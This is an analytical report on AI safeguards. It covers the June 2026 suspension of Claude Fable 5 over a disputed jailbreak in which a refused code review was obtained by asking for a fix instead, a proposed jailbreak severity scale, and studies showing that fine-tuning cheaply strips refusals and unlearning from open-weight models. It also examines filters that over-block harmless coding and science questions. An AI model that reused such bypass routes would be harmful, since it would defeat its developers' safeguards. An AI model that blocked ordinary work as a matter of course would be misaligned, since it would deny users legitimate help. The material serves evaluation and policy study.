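Much of the detailed evidence on filters comes from Anthropic, which wrote the rules, chose the questions, built the grader and sells the guarded model. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as British prime minister, made the general objection in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework." Without lying, a company could make its filter look strong by choosing questions that the filter handles well. The choice matters a great deal, since in Anthropic's first test, testers got past the filter on the hardest question in four reports and on the easiest in more than 30.

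Readers no longer have to rely on a company's word about how well its safety filters resist attack, because outsiders now test them and publish the failures. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's ranking is consistent with Anthropic's claim to have strong safeguards but reflects badly on two of its competitors. Anthropic has also published unfavourable results about its own safeguards, including the universal jailbreak found in its public challenge and those that experts found in 2026.

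Only the developer sees its ordinary traffic, so outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's measurements of false positives (0.38% and 0.05%). Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index launched on December 1, offers a partial substitute. It scores 56 models on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones about the same subjects, so a model can't reach the top by refusing everything. It tests hosted models through their developers' own services, with the same filters that customers encounter.

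The index uses prepared questions, which may not resemble what a toxicologist asks at work. It also gives refusals more weight than helpful answers, which is partly a value judgement. Developers could let an independent auditor read a random sample of blocked conversations, with names removed, and publish the share in each subject that were harmless. That would show how much the filters hinder the professionals they block most often.

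## A disputed jailbreak: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Tests of filters measure how many attacks get through, but not how much a single bypass matters. In June 2026, Anthropic's newest models were offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement over one bypass.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

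On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic did not take them down. At 5:21 p.m. it received an export control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

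The directive required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, his department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, but the specific terms of those commitments remained undisclosed.

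### What the Amazon report showed

The most detailed public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws and runs the security firm Luta Security. Anthropic sent her the report privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with deliberate flaws, and asked three Claude models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

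The administration considered this a serious breach. It said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In his letter, Lutnick attributed the order to fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

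Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, described the flaws shown in the demonstration as few, minor and previously known. On June 30 the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But all eight other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also demonstrate the exploit. Many less capable models could also find the flaws described in the report.

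Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a bypass. She argued that defenders need models that can repair code and write tests to confirm the repair, and that no developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these particular outputs gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could unlock. The researchers used code with known or planted flaws, which is too easy a test to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. A better test would apply the technique to code whose flaws only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities at that level, but its published comparison covers only the examples in the report.

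Moussouris is right that asking for a repair is ordinary work. The exploit demonstration is a harder case. One way to check a patch is to attack the program and see whether the attack still works, but an intruder can use the same script to look for unpatched machines.

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their view that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. This view supported Anthropic's conclusion but contradicted its claim that Mythos 5 was better at this than any other model. Moussouris signed the letter, but she wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the Amazon report, so the letter adds expert opinion about the models but not a second review of the evidence.

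### Interests and access to the evidence

Amazon had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to worry about it. It is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and resells its models, and the cut-off affected Amazon's own cloud service. Amazon said publicly that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" but declined to give details. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that it was unclear whether the government had requested the tests, although one unnamed source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

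The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, denied that the dispute was connected to the suspension. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details.

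Anthropic had a product to restore, had confidentially filed to go public, and chose which outside expert saw the report. According to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, Anthropic was not paying Moussouris. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. However, she had spent years arguing that export controls hurt defenders, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report. Her description of what the researchers did is therefore more useful than her verdict on it, because Amazon or the government could easily have corrected a factual error.

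Officials published neither the order nor a technical justification for it. In a June 18 letter, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the order's factual basis and technical evaluation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog noted that Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order restricted all foreign nationals and did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

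Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. If the suspicion was well founded, it would be the best argument for the government's haste, and officials could have shown Anthropic the evidence in confidence.

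### Reporting a jailbreak to the government

In coordinated disclosure, the vendor reproduces a flaw and judges its severity before anyone else acts. In this case, the report went to officials who could suspend the model but not fix it. Anthropic had a few hours to respond and had received no written description of the threat. It is unclear whether Amazon had warned Anthropic first.

There are good reasons to tell a government about some jailbreaks. A developer may ignore a report, as xAI appeared to do with Barton-Cooper's, and intelligence agencies may know about attackers that the developer can't see. Pausing a hosted model is reversible. If officials had believed the bypass was broad, pausing the model for several days while they checked would have been a reasonable precaution, even if it seriously disrupted users.

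But officials needed some way to decide which jailbreaks justify a pause. The mere existence of a jailbreak was not a useful criterion, because Britain's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell below Mythos's level. Under that standard, the bypass mattered only if it gave users Mythos-level abilities, and the two sides never agreed on a way to test this.

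Export law was also poorly suited to the purpose, because it restricts users by nationality, while the concern was what the model would do for an attacker. As a result, American defenders lost the model too. Axios quoted a person familiar with the matter who called the outcome "a de-facto licensing regime", and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could make AI companies less open with the government.

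The suspension shows that a widely used model can be shut down within about a day over a jailbreak report whose severity is disputed. That gives developers, governments and the people who find jailbreaks a strong reason to agree beforehand on how to measure severity. A single case can't establish how officials would treat a different company, particularly one with no history of conflict with the administration, and outsiders can't tell whether the suspension prevented any attacks.

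### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

The disagreement came partly from how Anthropic had set its filters. In early July, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
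| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic blocks part of the third class to maintain what it calls a *safety margin*. A classifier can't place every request correctly, so the company allows only requests that look clearly safe, which means blocking some harmless ones. A dangerous request that looks somewhat safer than it is is still blocked. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

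Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one only gets a user into the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction was "bypassed within days". Both descriptions can be true. A wider margin creates more ways to defeat the filter without obtaining anything dangerous, so a cautious developer may attract more alarming headlines than a careless one.

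Anthropic's classification of the Amazon bypass is still debatable. Its list puts exploit development in the high-risk class, and Fable 5 had written one exploit demonstration. The company could reply that a demonstration any small model can write doesn't belong with serious exploits. That reading is sensible, but the company published the list only after the dispute, so nobody could have applied it on June 12.

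To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained another classifier to block the technique in the report. The company says the classifier succeeds in more than 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, its view is hard to reconcile with the reason for the suspension.

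The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks in general. FAR.AI's tests that summer, which found no universal jailbreak among 1,500 attacks, are better evidence of its overall resistance.

The change also wrongly blocked more requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked requests. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She added that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos and that other US developers would now feel pressure to make their own filters oversensitive.

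Outside tests give some idea of how much Fable 5's filters reduce its overall performance. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The science questions mostly don't concern software, so the cybersecurity filters can't explain the first result, but it does show how many harmless questions filters with a wide margin can catch.

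Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology classifier so that it triggered on far fewer harmless requests than at launch, as described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The versions Anthropic released in September also had looser cybersecurity filters.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Along with the four classes, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It drew up the scale with Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

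- **Capability gain (G)** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth (B)** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization (W)** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
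- **Discoverability (D)** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

If G is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum G + B + W + D determines a provisional level. The assessor can't lower this level but can raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by some factor, just as adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. But on such a scale, a score of zero leaves the risk unchanged instead of reducing it to zero, so capability gain needs its own rule.

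Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. Breadth would be 0 if the technique found only this flaw, but an assessor could still raise the result to critical, because a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for doing so. If the same jailbreak found Log4Shell today, the model's answer would be the same, but the capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects the flaw, and scoring would stop at CJS-0.

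*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's other examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### Disputes the scale could leave open

The bypass's severity rating depends on the baseline for capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon bypass scores zero and is informational, however easy it is to use. But an assessor who suspects that the technique would achieve more on harder code might give it, hypothetically, scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 6. A one-point disagreement about capability gain would then be enough to move the bypass from informational to a ranked severity level. Measuring uplift is the right idea, but Anthropic's defence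 in June rested on this same axis, which is a reason to have others set the baseline.

The draft is also unclear about which tools count as existing ones. Anthropic included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that could write the exploit demonstration, although OpenAI intended GPT-5.5 to refuse such requests from ordinary users or give them a harmless substitute. Either OpenAI's safeguards missed the request or the testers had wider access than the public does. If a rival's poorly guarded model counts towards the baseline, one company's weak filters lower the severity of jailbreaks of every other company's models. A sounder baseline would give most weight to open-weight models, because no developer can later withdraw them or filter their output.

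Another problem is that a technique can score 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is reasonable as an estimate of current danger, since few attackers can use a method they don't know. But it lowers the overall score during an embargo, when the developer should be working hardest on a fix and somebody else may find the technique independently. A developer could also improve its own scores by binding reporters to silence. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses for ordinary flaws, avoids these problems by keeping a flaw's basic severity separate from the current threat. Jailbreaks could also have two scores, one that assumes the technique is public and one for the present.

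The draft does not say who would settle disputes. Under the floor rule, a company cannot lower a finished score, but it can still choose low scores at the start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join, but the clearing house they propose would do the grading itself. CAISI would be one candidate to settle disputes with the US government, since it has already tested Fable 5, but it is part of the department that imposed the controls.

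A jailbreak's score also doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. Anthropic promised to start on preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It set no comparable deadlines for lower levels and did not specify a level at which a government should step in.

### Reporting after the suspension

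Anthropic also opened a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and set up a team to monitor its main reporting channels 24 hours a day. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Under these terms, Amazon's researchers would have had a clear way to report to Anthropic.

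The programme does not pay. That matters little for minor findings, but a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could take an expert a great deal of time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic has warned that researchers without well-paid channels may sell jailbreaks on the black market. This programme is open, while Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks is secretive, and they attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. The timing supports their explanation, although secrecy is also easier to justify when the output could help someone build a weapon.

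By November the idea of a severity scale had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, that is modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much as Anthropic's draft does. Competitors are less likely than a single company to accept a baseline that suits one product. But they all benefit from low scores, so an industry scale needs an outside assessor as much as Anthropic's does.

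## Experiments on safeguards in open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion, can leave out any safety filter. Refusal behavior is trained into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. A lasting safeguard therefore has to survive retraining by someone trying to remove it.

### How little it takes to remove refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured how much retraining it takes to remove a model's safeguards in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through an API. For training, they used between 10 and 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then sent each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

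Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the share of its answers that received the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with fifty. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary, harmless instructions, also raised the share, to 16%. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own work could therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

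Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training changes a model only superficially. The dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, and a little training makes it accessible again. Developers have tried to fix this either by making the safeguard harder to train away or by keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated the attack during training. Their method, TAR, first suppresses the model's dangerous knowledge. It then repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, checks how much knowledge has come back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

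a × D(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ)

- **attack(θ)** is the model after a simulated attack.
- **D** is low when the attacked model's predictions about dangerous text are close to random.
- **R** is low when the model, before any attack, still handles ordinary text well.
- **a** and **b** set how much each goal counts.

The team tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. The table shows the percentage of biosecurity questions answered correctly. RMU is an earlier method of suppressing knowledge.

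| Safeguard | General knowledge | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

TAR resisted tampering far better than RMU, but it lowered the model's general-knowledge score by more than 12 points, which few developers would accept. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary model.

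A retest in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later cast doubt on the main result. It used the published TAR model and original code to rerun three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. In the most successful run of each attack, the model scored above 60% on the biosecurity questions, close to the unprotected model's score. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely. Small changes to ordinary training settings made the attack succeed consistently. TAR seemed to work largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which an attacker can correct.

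Fine-tuning on harmless biology text also restored most of the score. That text could not have taught the model the missing answers, so TAR must have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Qi and colleagues found the same problem in another defence, RepNoise, where 100 harmless examples were enough. Tse and colleagues report that this weakness is common among "unlearning" methods, which try to delete knowledge after training.

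The average in the table's last column also makes TAR look more robust than it is. If 20 of the 26 attacks had left the model at chance accuracy and the other six had raised it to 69%, the average would still be about 35%, even though an attacker needs only one of those six. Most of the attacks were also variations on a single approach. Qi and colleagues suggest describing such defences the way the security industry rates safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

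Tests of different defences remain hard to compare because each team picks its own attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt to fix this by running the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering dangerous material out of training data is meant to keep a model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the total, and a small classifier then selected which of those to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

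The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On biosecurity questions that didn't show the possible answers, they did no better than chance. The team then fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring out any biosecurity knowledge, as one would expect if the models had never learned it.

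The filter failed when the missing facts were in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, much as a search tool would. The filtered models then answered well. Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the models from answering well. But no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

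Once a model can use the web, how much protection filtering its training data gives depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect the uplift to be limited, because anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model. But a novice may not know what to look for, and a model that lacks knowledge of the subject may not either. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better in their own field than non-experts do, but they know of no test of whether the same is true of large models. Such a test would show how much protection remains when a filtered model has web access.

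Filtering also seems to work only against factual knowledge. In other studies, removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a willingness to be abusive can arise from almost anything. Developers therefore still need to train models to refuse requests involving harassment or fraud, and that training is easy to undo.

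### What it costs to undo a filter

An attack of ten thousand steps is cheap for anyone who could afford a laboratory. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200.

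O'Brien and colleagues reply that good training data will be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. Their argument is plausible for unpublished laboratory know-how, but much less so for anything an attacker can download.

The forum post adds that safeguards that rely on the cost of computing weaken every year. It combines estimates for hardware and algorithms to calculate that the cost of reaching a given performance falls 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a safeguard would have to cost about $740,000 to remove today for removal to still cost $10,000 in three years. If only hardware improved, by 1.4 times a year, $27,000 would be enough. The post acknowledges that the faster rate is a rough extrapolation, but even $27,000 is far more than filtering has achieved.

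*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested a newer method, which filters medical text out of the training data and also trains the model, at intervals, to get worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to *Deep Ignorance*, a $50 attack would cost $1,000, which would discourage the idly curious but not a funded group.

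### Viruses left out of biological models

Some open-weight models are trained on biological sequences. Evo 2, which was trained on the genomes of more than 128,000 species, predicts the next letter of DNA much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. They kept viruses that infect bacteria, and in September 2025 researchers used Evo 2 to design one that outperformed an existing virus in the laboratory. The exclusion therefore concerns an ability, virus design, that the model has shown with viruses that infect bacteria.

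*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of whether fine-tuning can restore abilities that data filtering removed. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the genomes excluded from its training data. But no unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody can tell how much ability the filtering removed or how much the fine-tuning restored.

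Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out the viral data made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. However, most of the loss was in a single family, the retroviruses. Some other families showed almost none, so a developer who looked only at the average would overestimate the protection.

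Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, nearly all of them public, restored almost all of the lost capability. The computing cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. This cost rose by a factor of 9 to 16 between the 150-million and 650-million-parameter models, and by a factor of 3 to 6 between the 650-million and 3-billion-parameter models. The forum post concluded that filters could price out attackers only if the cost of removal grew faster than model size, or if the methods became many times stronger. The cost grew faster than model size in the first step but may not have in the second. With one training run per model, the trend is too uncertain to extrapolate to models a hundred times larger.

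The team concluded that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data. In line with this conclusion, they released neither the weights nor the fine-tuning code.

### Attacking gpt-oss before releasing it

If users can remove all of a model's safeguards, its developer needs to know what the model could do without them. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger version of gpt-oss to be harmful before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

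OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its other abilities. It then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. OpenAI compared the results with those of its hosted model o3, which it had rated below its "high" danger threshold, and of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

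In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In cybersecurity, it stayed below o3 throughout and, like o3, solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases the release decision on two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the "high" threshold, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The company answered no to both. The first question sets a limit that doesn't depend on competitors, while the second tests marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues consider both important because small increases in risk can add up.

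This is a much better basis for a decision than counting how often the released version refuses. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead and was conservative in that respect. But the test can miss abilities that a better-equipped attacker would find. The team used little training data and did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also ran the test on its own product, although SecureBio and the evaluator METR gave feedback.

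The experiment also suggests that mild filtering may be inadequate. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but the remaining text was evidently enough to learn from, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

### The strongest open-weight models of 2026

Few other developers had published anything comparable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which appeared a month before gpt-oss, found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with safeguards removed.

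The question became more pressing in August 2026, when Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of software attacks. A model that close to the frontier would have had trouble passing OpenAI's first question for cybersecurity. Z.AI's staged release gave its security partners a head start, but it doesn't restrain users once they have the weights.

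Built-in safeguards cannot yet justify releasing a model like GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, acknowledge that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. They call mathematically verifiable limits on a model promising, but nobody has demonstrated such limits on a frontier model. The case for release therefore has to rest on low uplift, defenders' preparations or the benefits of openness.

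### Openness against recall

Outside research is the clearest benefit of open release in these experiments. Qi and colleagues needed TAR's published model and code to show that it was fragile, and O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could attack them. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters were enough for this work, so it supports releasing small models more than releasing the most powerful ones. Some questions need larger models, including how the effort needed to undo filtering grows with model size.

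Privacy and access are stronger arguments for capable open-weight models. A hospital, for example, can run one without sending patient records to anyone. Filtering weapons-related biology out of the training data would have little effect on the hospital but would affect a vaccine laboratory more, because the laboratory needs some of the same virology. The laboratory could fine-tune the knowledge back in for about what an attacker would pay, so the filter mainly stops people who lack the skill or the data.

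*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods used to filter out information about weapons can also suppress any information a developer or government dislikes, and that filtering a public dataset affects other developers who train on it without knowing it was filtered. Users can at least add the missing information back to a model with open weights.

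A developer who releases a model's weights can't correct mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded. The first public version of TAR scored near chance on biosecurity questions in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues presented the questions in the model's normal chat format. A second version fixed this but became overcautious about harmless biology. The old copies of this small research model posed little risk. If a model with gpt-oss's three million downloads a month had the same flaw, flawed copies would stay in use for years. Mistakes in a filter are especially slow to fix because the developer has to train the model again from the beginning.

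For the most dangerous subjects, a developer can release two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one, made by training the filtered model on the missing material. They had hosted models in mind, but the developer could also release the filtered model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues propose letting a hosted filtered model look up sensitive material for approved users, which would turn its ability to use facts in the prompt into an advantage. The vaccine laboratory would then get the virology it needs, but only by sending its questions to the developer's servers.

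## Scraped datasets: audits, withdrawals and surviving copies

Researchers often release scraped training data separately from any model, so that others can use it. These datasets can contain billions of items, too many for people to check one by one, so those who compile them may unknowingly release illegal images and private documents.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed people's résumés. CommonPool's curators had run a face detector so that the download program could blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that the detector missed real faces in at least 100 million images.

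In the curators' test, the detector found about 90.5% of faces. If the 100 million images with missed faces are the remaining 9.5%, CommonPool has roughly a billion images with faces, and a detector that found 99% would still have missed about ten million. Users can also turn off the blurring, and the published face coordinates make the faces easy to extract.

### Links instead of images

CommonPool and its predecessor, LAION-5B, are tables of links, captions and technical details drawn from the web archive Common Crawl. They don't include the images themselves, which users download from the original sites by running a program. LAION, a nonprofit that builds open datasets, released LAION-5B in 2022 with more than 5.8 billion entries.

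Distributing links instead of images mainly protects the distributor, which avoids handing out copies of other people's photographs. It also gives the people pictured some protection, because new users of the dataset can't download an image from a website that has deleted it. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies online harms, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the LAION-5B links his team checked were dead.

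However, anyone who downloaded the images before the links died still has them. A user who downloads from every link also stores whatever is there, including illegal material. Links also let the distributor disclaim responsibility. Hong and colleagues report that when someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed, a LAION author replied that the website hosting them was responsible. Dead links also prevent auditors from seeing images that a model was trained on earlier.

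### MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and Tiny Images

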